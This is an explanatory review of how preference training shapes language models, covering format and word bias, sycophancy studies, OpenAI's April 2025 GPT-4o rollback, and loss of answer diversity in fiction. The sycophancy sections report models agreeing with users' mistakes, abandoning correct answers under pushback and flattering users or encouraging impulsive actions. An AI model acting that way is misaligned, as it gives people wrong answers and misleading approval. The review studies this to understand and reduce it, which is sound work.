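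Deleting every comparison that contained a list or bold text worked poorly, because it removed 57 per cent of the pairs and made the reward model less accurate. Splitting the reward into one score for quality and another for format worked better, cutting the preference for lists from 92.5 per cent to about 54 per cent with little loss of accuracy.

### Stock words

The evidence on vocabulary is weaker. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had a base Llama 3.2 model and its Instruct version continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the Instruct model's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Of the 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more often than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real abstracts.

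Juzek and Ward think preference training is the most likely cause, since they know of no evidence that instruction tuning has this effect. Their comparison cannot separate the effects of the two, because the Instruct model had undergone both.

They therefore tested the preference directly. They had the Instruct model write many versions of the same abstracts, then built 30 pairs of similar length in which one version contained far more of the favoured words. They recruited participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often recruit raters there. Participants chose the version with more favoured words in 52.4 per cent of 4,039 ratings.

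Juzek and Ward excluded any text containing "delve" or 20 other notorious AI words, because readers have begun to react against them, so the result isn't direct evidence about those words. Readers may already be reacting against "nuanced" too. In pairs where the wordier version included it, that version won only 46.6 per cent of the time.

The preference may also be due to chance. It is highly significant in a simple test that treats all the ratings as independent, but they aren't, because each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received over a hundred ratings. Juzek and Ward's second model accounts for this repetition, but it tests whether the preferred share differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with a half. The estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above a half, a difference that chance could easily produce.

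Even taken at face value, a 52.4 per cent preference corresponds to a reward difference of only about 0.1. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.1, that difference would multiply the odds of the favoured version by about 2.6. Use of "nuanced" rose more than eightyfold, so something else contributed unless the penalty was much weaker.

### Agreement with the user

Agreeing with the user can affect more than presentation, because an assistant that agrees with a mistake gives a wrong answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined 15,000 human comparisons that Anthropic had used to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model used these labels to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently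 among the best predictors. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances of being chosen. No feature changed those chances by more than about 6 percentage points, roughly the same as the preference for bullet points in the invented example.

The team also wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that corrected the user with persuasive answers that agreed. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It favoured the correction much more often when it came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

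Shapira and colleagues found a similar split in public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as their theory predicts. A reward model can therefore score corrections higher on most questions and still lead an assistant to agree with a substantial minority of mistakes.

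Sycophancy could also come from something other than raters' tastes. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that all of them answered correctly, then pushed back with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model gave in 12 per cent of the time after SFT and 32 per cent after DPO. Reinforcement learning left the rate about the same.

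Yet the DPO data contained no clear examples of a model giving in to pushback. Only 4 per cent of the data were conversations with more than one turn, and in the 11 examples where a user corrected a fact, both answers complied. For about half of the pairs, Ai2 labelled an answer from a large Qwen model as preferred and one from a tiny model as rejected, without anyone judging them. The large model happened to give in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. The student that Blank and colleagues trained on pairs of this kind gave in 35 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent when they swapped the labels.

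DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and here that included a tendency that no reader could see in any single pair. Across 15 combinations of teachers, the ratio of the two teachers' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in how often the students gave in. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did.

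This does not necessarily contradict Moskvoretskii and colleagues' finding that Olmo 3's sycophancy direction weakened at DPO, because they measured the model's response to an artificial push rather than to a user's objection.

The stage at which sycophancy appears also depends on the behaviour being measured. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. When the prompt itself included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even base models shifted towards B, and they shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Later training mostly preserved this ranking of sources.

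The pattern was different when the user challenged an answer the model had already given. When told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while trained models often dropped them, especially when their confidence in them had been low. This behaviour was already present after SFT. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. Blank and colleagues also saw a slight fall in Tülu 3, but when they retrained its DPO stage on pairs from the large and tiny Qwen models, the rate more than doubled. Preference training can evidently increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the data.

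Yao and colleagues warn that counting changed answers can mislead, because a more certain model may change its answer less often even if the user's opinion influences it just as strongly. Later training made models much more certain, increasing their first choice's lead over the runner-up by a factor of about two to twenty. Both results held in larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. But they tested only single-letter answers, so the study can't show how a model behaves when it explains or reasons first.

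### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT shows that a large developer's checks can miss the effects of these pressures. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

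OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

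An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.4 above. If the thumbs signal has 25% of the total weight, the flattering answer scores 0.05 lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.04 higher, and training starts to make flattery more common. OpenAI has not published its weights or any experiment that isolates the effect of the new signal.

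Before the release, the automatic evaluations generally looked good, including those for behaviour. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares it with the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update based on the positive results despite the testers' unease.

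By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on the night of 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In it, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account of 2 May, it added that it would test for sycophancy before future releases and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good.

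### Immediate approval and later benefit

People may want longer, warmer and more structured answers, in which case preference training is working as intended. Lambert points out that average users often prefer a fuller answer to a terse one. Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model, climbed ten places on Arena after preference training that also made its answers longer, and he judges the extra length helped people. But models don't always need longer answers to be popular. He attributes the success of Meta's Llama 3 models on the same site to answers that were more succinct and clever than their competitors'.

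A vote or a thumbs-up records what someone thinks of an answer just after reading it. This first impression is good evidence of the value of many stylistic qualities. Someone following a recipe can see at once that numbered steps make it easier to use. First impressions are less reliable for length, because a long answer can seem thorough to someone who hasn't checked whether the extra paragraphs contain anything useful. They can be misleading when an answer agrees with the user. Someone who is told that a bad business plan is brilliant may be delighted at first and find out the truth only after spending money on it.

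The people who rate answers may also differ from the people who use the model. Juzek and Ward note that most complaints about words like "delve" come from the Global North, while companies often hire raters elsewhere. Collecting ratings from users would solve that problem but could increase sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since that person shares any mistake in the prompt. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that OpenAI added came from users rating answers to their own prompts.

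There is little direct evidence of how far users' approval of an answer diverges from its benefit to them. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy and finds that current work does not evaluate how people perceive it. The GPT-4o case shows that a favourable A/B test can miss a problem that becomes obvious within days of a wider release. But OpenAI published no figures on whether users were worse off, and the users who complained may not have been those who pressed thumbs-up. In a better test, the same people would rate an answer when they receive it and again after acting on it.

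## Why post-trained models give similar answers

Preference training can make an idea more common in a model's answers, just as it can make bullet points more common. If raters slightly favour comparing time to a river, the model may give that comparison to most people who ask for a metaphor about time. Researchers detect this by giving a model the same request many times and comparing the answers.

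According to Karouzos and colleagues, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) found that RLHF made answers more alike, both for the same prompt and across different prompts. Researchers now disagree mostly about what causes this loss of diversity.

### Three measures of variety

Suppose a model gives three metaphors: "Time is a river", "The years flow downstream" and "Time is a thief". The simplest measure of their variety counts distinct word sequences. For single words, 9 of the 12 are different, so the answers score 75 per cent. Researchers usually count longer sequences too and correct for the length of the answers.

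A second measure compares meanings. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1$ to $e_K$, the mean distance is:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

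For simplicity, suppose the first two metaphors have a similarity of 1, and the thief metaphor has a similarity of 0 to both. The three distances are then 0, 1 and 1, and their mean is 0.67.

The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. It arranges them in a $K \times K$ table, divides every entry by $K$ and finds the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which show how the answers divide among independent directions:

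$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The score is 1 when all answers are identical and $K$ when they are all unrelated. In the example, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which gives a score of 1.9. This is slightly below 2 because the river idea appears twice as often as the thief idea.

If the model had repeated "Time is a river" word for word in place of the second metaphor, the word score would have dropped from 75 to 42 per cent, and the other two measures would have stayed the same. A model can therefore vary its wording considerably without varying its ideas.

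*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports how well measures of diversity detect differences that people wrote deliberately. In one test, crowd workers had written either five different continuations of a text or five paraphrases of a single continuation. Counting distinct word sequences distinguished the two kinds of set with 51 per cent accuracy, about as well as guessing, while sentence embeddings reached 76 to 85 per cent. On a larger related test, the word measure reached about 74 per cent, still below the embeddings.

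### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from each of their 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters. Their 15 tasks included mathematics, code, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. They removed any written reasoning and measured only the final answers. The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, averaged over the tasks, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

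| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93 |

The Instruct line starts from the Think line's SFT checkpoint, which had 38 per cent of the base model's variety. The Instruct line's own SFT stage raised this to 62 per cent. The Think line's SFT examples came from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct line's came from more sources, including several GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference in variety to this wider range of sources. But the Instruct dataset also left out written reasoning and added examples of tool use, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

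DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which may have had little left. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety, but its versions were less capable, solving 50 to 61 per cent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct.

Averaged over the tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers out of 16 to about 1.8. The final models said much the same thing each time but still varied their wording. The length-adjusted count of distinct word sequences held steady or rose. On story prompts, this measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for the Think line, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

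A fourth measure used a classifier to judge whether one answer contradicted another or followed from it. On questions about contested values, the Think model's answers still contradicted one another fairly often. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether this came from a real range of positions or from incoherence.

Written reasoning might cause the sameness by leading the model to the same conclusion each time. The team tested this by starting each Think answer with an empty reasoning block, which made the model reply directly. Variety rose only slightly, by 0.025 on an instruction-following test, where the base model's lead was 0.153, and by 0.046 on stories. Accuracy on six tasks fell by 8 to 32 per cent. The test is somewhat artificial because the models had not been trained with empty blocks, but it suggests that the sameness comes from the models' parameters rather than from reasoning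 before answering.

### When sameness is a benefit

Some of the variety in a model's answers comes from mistakes. If the correct answer to a sum is 12, and a base model answers 12, 12, 15 and 9, a post-trained model that answers 12 every time has lost only wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore used six tasks with checkable answers and measured the distances among all the answers, then among only the correct ones.

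On the instruction-following test, 83 per cent of the loss of variety remained among correct answers, so training had mostly narrowed the range of good responses. The share was 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics and 38 per cent for MBPP, a programming test. It was below 10 per cent on HumanEval, another programming test, so nearly all the variety lost had been errors.

This kind of sameness helps someone who needs one correct answer. On the school mathematics problems, training mainly made the models give the correct answer reliably. The base model solved 56 per cent of the problems on a single attempt, but with 16 attempts every model solved at least 94 per cent of them at least once.

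When a model gives similar answers, a developer gains little by drawing many of them and taking a majority vote. Voting added 24 percentage points to the base model's score but only 0.4 to that of the Think model, whose 16 answers were nearly identical. Voting also lowers the score when the most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it lowered every model's score.

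Brainstorming prompts and contested questions have no single correct answer to converge on. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and controversial subjects, the Think line lost 78 per cent of the base model's variety. Embedding distance can't show whether any viewpoints disappeared, or which ones.

### Models that can describe variety but not produce it

A model that keeps giving one answer may still hold information about the others. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with 70 per cent probability and B with 30 per cent. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it always answered B. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 per cent of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52 per cent.

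When asked in a single call to describe the first distribution, the model correctly gave 70 and 30, but this is a weak test of knowledge because those numbers were in the prompt. A second experiment is more informative because the model had to supply the numbers. Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents by giving the model a persona, asking it a question and pooling the answers from many personas. The experiment did this with 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, and 57 per cent of the combinations of persona and question produced the same answer in all 50 calls.

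The team then asked the model once, without a persona, how the public's answers were distributed. They compared both methods with Pew's results using total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. The model's single estimate was off by 0.22 on average, and the pooled persona answers were off by 0.46. Giving the personas the demographics of Pew's respondents didn't help. GPT-4o evidently had useful information about how people disagree, but repeated sampling didn't reveal it.

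Raising the temperature, which evens out the probabilities of the next token, can't correct such extreme cases. For some of the artificial distributions, the first choice was so much more likely than the others that correcting it would have required a temperature of about 17, and the service allowed at most 2.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't restore lost variety through changes at the time of use alone. But their experiment tested only the removal of reasoning, and the survey result shows that rewording a request can recover at least some of the variety that repeated sampling misses.

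### Similar answers from different companies

Models from different companies also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, 50 times each. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

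Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may give similar answers because they share training data or learn from text written by other models. The second explanation would fit with the spread of distillation, since student models pick up their teachers' sentence patterns. But the study compared finished models, so it can't show how much of the resemblance began in post-training rather than in pretraining, where companies use much of the same web text.

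Much of the high similarity between models' answers comes from answering the same question. Two answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format even if their ideas have nothing in common, whereas the reference point Jiang and colleagues give, a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, is for answers to unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) went back to the original answers and measured pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they identified the ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of same-model pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, so answering the same question does not explain all of the similarity.

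The best-known example in the original study is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of the answers, Jiang and colleagues saw a large group about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues used answers from 43 of the study's models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90 per cent of the answers and weaving in 3 per cent, with the rest spread over many other images, so rivers dominated even more than the plot suggested. However, time was an unusually strong example of similarity, because its answers were among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer's team tried on newer models.

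People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study includes human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect some from crowd workers but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### Three explanations

The first explanation is the breadth of the SFT examples. A model that copies two teachers learns a narrower range of answers than one that copies many. The recovery in Olmo 3's Instruct line supports this, yet the Think and Instruct lines ended with almost the same level of variety. Karouzos and colleagues infer that the data determine when and how sharply variety disappears, and that raising its final level probably requires a different training objective.

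Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, put the cause in preference data instead. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may choose the more typical of two equally good answers. The paper calls this typicality bias. It measures typicality by an answer's probability under the pretrained model and adds this to the reward:

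$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's actual quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. RLHF's optimum multiplies the reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. Because $e^{(\alpha/\beta) \log p}$ equals $p^{\alpha/\beta}$, putting this reward into the optimum gives:

$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

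Among equally good answers the last factor is constant, so training raises each answer's probability to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$ and rescales the results to add up to one. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6. Suppose two equally good answers start with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. The sixth powers of 0.6 and 0.4 are about 0.047 and 0.004, which rescale to 92 and 8 per cent. A mild preference for familiar answers has therefore cut the less familiar one from 40 to 8 per cent, even though it was just as good.

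*Verbalized Sampling* estimated $\alpha$ using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the difference in average log probability per token under a base model predicted which answer raters found more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 using Llama 3.1's largest base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5's. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of being rated more helpful.

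Raters favoured more probable text, but bias may not be the only reason. One of two equally correct answers can still be clearer or more complete, and clear writing may also be more predictable.

The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For answers of 200 tokens, an estimate of 0.57 for the average is equivalent to only about 0.003 for the total. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is then 1.03, which barely changes a 60 to 40 split. The bias could still matter between answers that differ more in typicality. An advantage of one standard deviation in typicality adds about 0.35 to the reward, which at the same $\beta$ multiplies the odds of the more typical answer by about 33.

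*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a third explanation, that maximising average reward narrows a model's answers even without narrow examples or biased raters. Suppose two answers receive rewards of 1 and 0.9. The average is highest when the model always gives the first, however small the gap. The penalty for moving away from the reference model limits this effect but does not remove it. If the two answers start out equally likely, the first ends up with a probability of 73 per cent when the penalty's weight, $\beta$, is 0.1, and almost 100 per cent when it is 0.01. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, which would make the probabilities proportional to the rewards, at 53 and 47 per cent.

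The objective seems to narrow answers most on the tasks it rewards. This may explain why RL-Zero kept 93 per cent of the base model's variety even though its training had no such penalty. That figure is an average that includes many tasks its training did not reward. During reinforcement learning, Instruct lost variety equal to 37 per cent of the base model's on school mathematics problems alone, where the reward favoured the usual correct method.

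### Which stage is responsible

Most of the loss of variety should appear at SFT if narrow examples are the main cause, and at DPO if raters' taste is. Khoriaty and colleagues measured variety in OLMo 2 by how hard an answer is for a separate base model to predict given the other answers, with a deduction for implausible text. On general requests, the score fell from 0.48 to 0.33 after SFT, 0.29 after DPO and 0.28 after reinforcement learning. SFT accounts for about three quarters of that decline, and for a little under two thirds of the decline on a second set of prompts designed to test variety.

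Some of the drop at SFT may come from the chat template, however, which only the later checkpoints received.

Jang, Kim and Lee also tested OLMo 2, measuring its error in sampling from a stated distribution. The error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning, so here SFT and DPO contributed about equally. They then added varying amounts of the difference between the base and SFT parameters to the base model, always using the same prompt. The error grew from 0.24 with none of the difference to 0.32 with all of it and 0.41 with 125 per cent. A change of template can't explain this increase, because only the parameters changed.

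More training alone does not cause this effect. A version of Qwen 2.5 with continued pretraining, mostly on code, had a slightly lower sampling error than its base model (0.17 against 0.20), while the instruction-tuned version's error was 0.54. In Mistral 7B, whose public description mentions SFT but no RLHF, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.45. Preference training is therefore not necessary for this effect, but it may still contribute indirectly, because the models that now generate many SFT examples have often had preference training.

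## What happens to fiction and how variety can be restored

The loss of variety is easy to notice in fiction, because someone who asks for a story may not want the one everybody else gets. Researchers have looked for sameness within and across stories, and have tried to reduce it by changing either the training or the prompt.

### Endings for other people's stories

Li and colleagues gave four 32-billion-parameter Olmo checkpoints the openings of human-written stories. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story off after 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent of its sentences, had every checkpoint write five endings from each point, and compared these with the original ending.

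To measure theme, they turned each sentence into an embedding and calculated its distance from the previous one. They then divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. Distances of 1, 1 and 1 would score 0, while distances of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 would score 0.71. A high score means that a story stays on one subject and then moves abruptly to another.

To measure emotion, the team labeled each sentence with a classifier and counted how many expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity, or no particular emotion. To measure style, they calculated how widely the endings varied in embeddings designed to capture how a text is written rather than what it is about. The table shows the results for *The New Yorker*, with the human spread of style set to 1.

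| Ending by | Unevenness of theme | Conflict | Surprise or curiosity | Neutral | Spread of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.105 | 20% | 21% | 29% | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 47% | 33% | 13% | 6.03 |
| After SFT | 0.089 | 11% | 26% | 35% | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | 8% | 14% | 43% | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 8% | 13% | 45% | 0.52 |

The theme score fell at SFT and again at DPO, then stayed the same. The final model's jumps were slightly longer on average than the human writers', but varied less in size. Shuffling the sentences lowered the human writers' score by 0.023 and the final model's by 0.005, so sentence order contributed much more to the unevenness of the human endings than to that of the model's.

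The emotional results are less clear. Li and colleagues write that all three emotional measures ended further from the human level than in the base model. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, and only by a small margin. The share of conflict was 27 percentage points above the human level in the base model and 12 points below it in the final one, so it ended closer. This weakens one of their arguments against the view that post-training acts like an editor calming an overwrought writer.

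The SFT model came closest to the human authors overall, with conflict and surprise or curiosity in 37 per cent of its sentences, compared with 41 per cent of theirs. DPO then cut the model's share to 22 per cent. The finished models in three other families scored between 33 and 39 per cent, much closer to the human level than Olmo.

The emotional gap was largest for *The New Yorker*, at 20 points, compared with 6 or 7 for the other two collections. The final model wrote much the same way for all three collections, rather than writing unusually flat endings for literary stories, and the *New Yorker* authors were furthest from that manner. The human averages spanned 17.8 points across the collections, while the model's spanned only 3.3. The gap in theme was different, as it was about as large for StoryStar as for *The New Yorker*.

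### How much of the change comes from the prompt

Only the later checkpoints received an instruction and a chat template, so the prompt changed along with the model between the base model and SFT. Li and colleagues tested the effect of the instruction by giving it to the base model as plain text. On the *New Yorker* stories, this alone cut the spread of style from 3.02 to 0.70 on the scale used for this comparison, and the SFT model scored 0.52. Most of the apparent effect of SFT on style in these stories therefore came from the instruction, but the instruction had little effect on style in the other two collections.

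The instruction cannot explain the change in theme, because it made the base model's endings slightly more uneven. But the test left out the chat template, which Yun and colleagues found can narrow answers by itself.

The base model is also an awkward comparison. Its endings for the *New Yorker* stories averaged 12 sentences, while the original authors' averaged 56, and its sentences were more than twice as long as theirs. The team sampled at a raised temperature of 1.2, so some of the base model's variety may be incoherence.

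Comparisons between the later checkpoints avoid these problems. When Li and colleagues compared the five endings each checkpoint wrote for the same opening, the variance in style was 83 per cent of the base model's after SFT and 37 per cent after DPO. The drop from SFT to DPO is their best evidence that preference training makes a model's fiction less varied.

### Elias in the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, studied what models write when given no opening to continue. They sent five plain requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo Think model. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 per cent contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51 per cent, "keeper" in 48 per cent and the name Elias in 26.5 per cent. Claude gave 56 per cent of its stories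 the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

These words are uncommon in human fiction. Elias appeared 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, compared with 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels and 4 times per million in the web fiction used to pretrain Olmo 3. In the fiction used for post-training, it appeared 53 times per million, more than in any other source checked but still far less than in the models' stories.

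Hamilton and Mimno then searched all 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data and found at least one of the 11 words in only 3,053. They appeared in 3 per cent of the stories used for SFT, 8 per cent of those for DPO and 11 per cent of those for reinforcement learning. This pattern is consistent with a small number of examples having a large effect late in training.

The link is only a correlation, because Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain a model without these stories to see whether Elias disappeared. For DPO, they also counted only the preferred answers. If the rejected answers mentioned Elias just as often, DPO would have done little to make the name more likely. They could not trace the words in the other three models, because the companies that made them do not publish their training data.

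They speculate that models learn to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content in many post-training stories, which leaves harmless figures such as lighthouse keepers. Typicality bias is not an obvious explanation, since Elias is rare in pretraining text, but he could still be a likely choice when someone asks for a story and gives no other details.

### One good story and many different ones

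A story about Elias may be good, and a reader who sees only that story has no reason to mind that thousands of others are similar. Ratings of single stories can therefore rise while the collection becomes more repetitive. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which help from AI improved individual stories but also made them more alike.

Olmo 3 shows the same contrast. Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini compare stories by the base model with stories by later checkpoints. It chose the final Instruct model's stories in 97 per cent of pairs, on the same kind of prompts where variety had fallen sharply. The figure was already 93 per cent after SFT. The RL-Zero models, which kept most of their variety, won only about half of their comparisons. The Instruct model probably won partly because a base model often fails to answer the prompt at all.

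Readers' preferences vary with their expertise. *The Reader is the Metric*, a 2025 review and analysis of reader-preference studies, reports that ordinary readers often prefer AI stories while experts favour human ones. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found the same split in a single experiment. When models wrote from prompts alone, 516 college-educated readers chose the AI text for its writing quality in 50 to 62 per cent of trials, depending on the model. For 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing, the odds of choosing the AI text were about one eighth of the odds of choosing the human text. These studies compare AI with human writers, not base models with post-trained ones, but they suggest that a developer who relies on ordinary users' ratings may miss objections that experts would raise.

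*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions on tasks that reward unpredictability. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7, while the base model favoured it only slightly.

In a game of hide-and-seek, the opponent knew the model's probabilities and always searched the most likely hiding place. A perfectly random player would escape about 86 per cent of the time. The 70-billion-parameter base model escaped 76 per cent of the time, its SFT version 53 per cent and the fully trained Tülu 3 model 33 per cent.

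West and Potts also held poetry contests on four everyday topics. For each topic, crowd workers compared five four-line poems from the base model with five from each of two post-trained models. Base-model poems won all four contests for originality, none for pleasantness and one for overall preference. Across the poems, preference rose with pleasantness but not with originality, which may help explain why preference training does not preserve originality. The test covered only 20 poems per model and picked the best poem in each contest, so it is weak evidence about the average poem.

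Variety in a model's answers is also worth little if few of them are usable. If only 4 of a base model's 16 attempts are stories, a reader gets at most 4 different stories. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted variety only among valid outputs and found that post-training increased the variety of meaning. Preference training also increased the variety of wording in creative writing.

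### Rewarding unusual answers

Ordinary preference training pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, however common the winner is. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed how the pairs are chosen and left the DPO loss as it was. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
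2. A threshold separates a group of good answers from a group of poor ones. If scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 30 per cent, answers scoring at least 7 are good and those scoring at most 3 are poor.
3. The most unusual good answer becomes the preferred one, and the most ordinary poor answer becomes the rejected one.

An answer can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it contains words that are rare among the other answers, or if another language model picks it as unusual. A wider threshold admits more unusual answers but also weaker ones.

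Lanchantin and colleagues asked a small Llama model for random characters with a name, birthplace and job. On average, 24 per cent of these details were unique among the valid answers. Training with DPO on freshly generated answers reduced this to 9 per cent, and DivPO raised it to 54 per cent without lowering the reward model's score.

They then asked for five keywords for a story with a given title. With a threshold of 30 per cent, DivPO produced 74.6 per cent more distinct words than DPO, while the reward score was 6.4 per cent lower. The gain shrank when the original Llama model turned the keywords into one-paragraph stories. Those based on DivPO's keywords had about 15 per cent more distinct words than those based on DPO's, and their reward score was 2 per cent lower. The experiment does not test how a DivPO model writes a story itself, and stories with more distinct words do not necessarily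 have more distinct plots.

The method requires access to the model's parameters and many extra answers, 100 per prompt in the keyword experiment. Li and colleagues mention a related approach by Chung and colleagues (2025), deviation-weighted DPO, which puts a measure of how unusual an answer is into the DPO loss.

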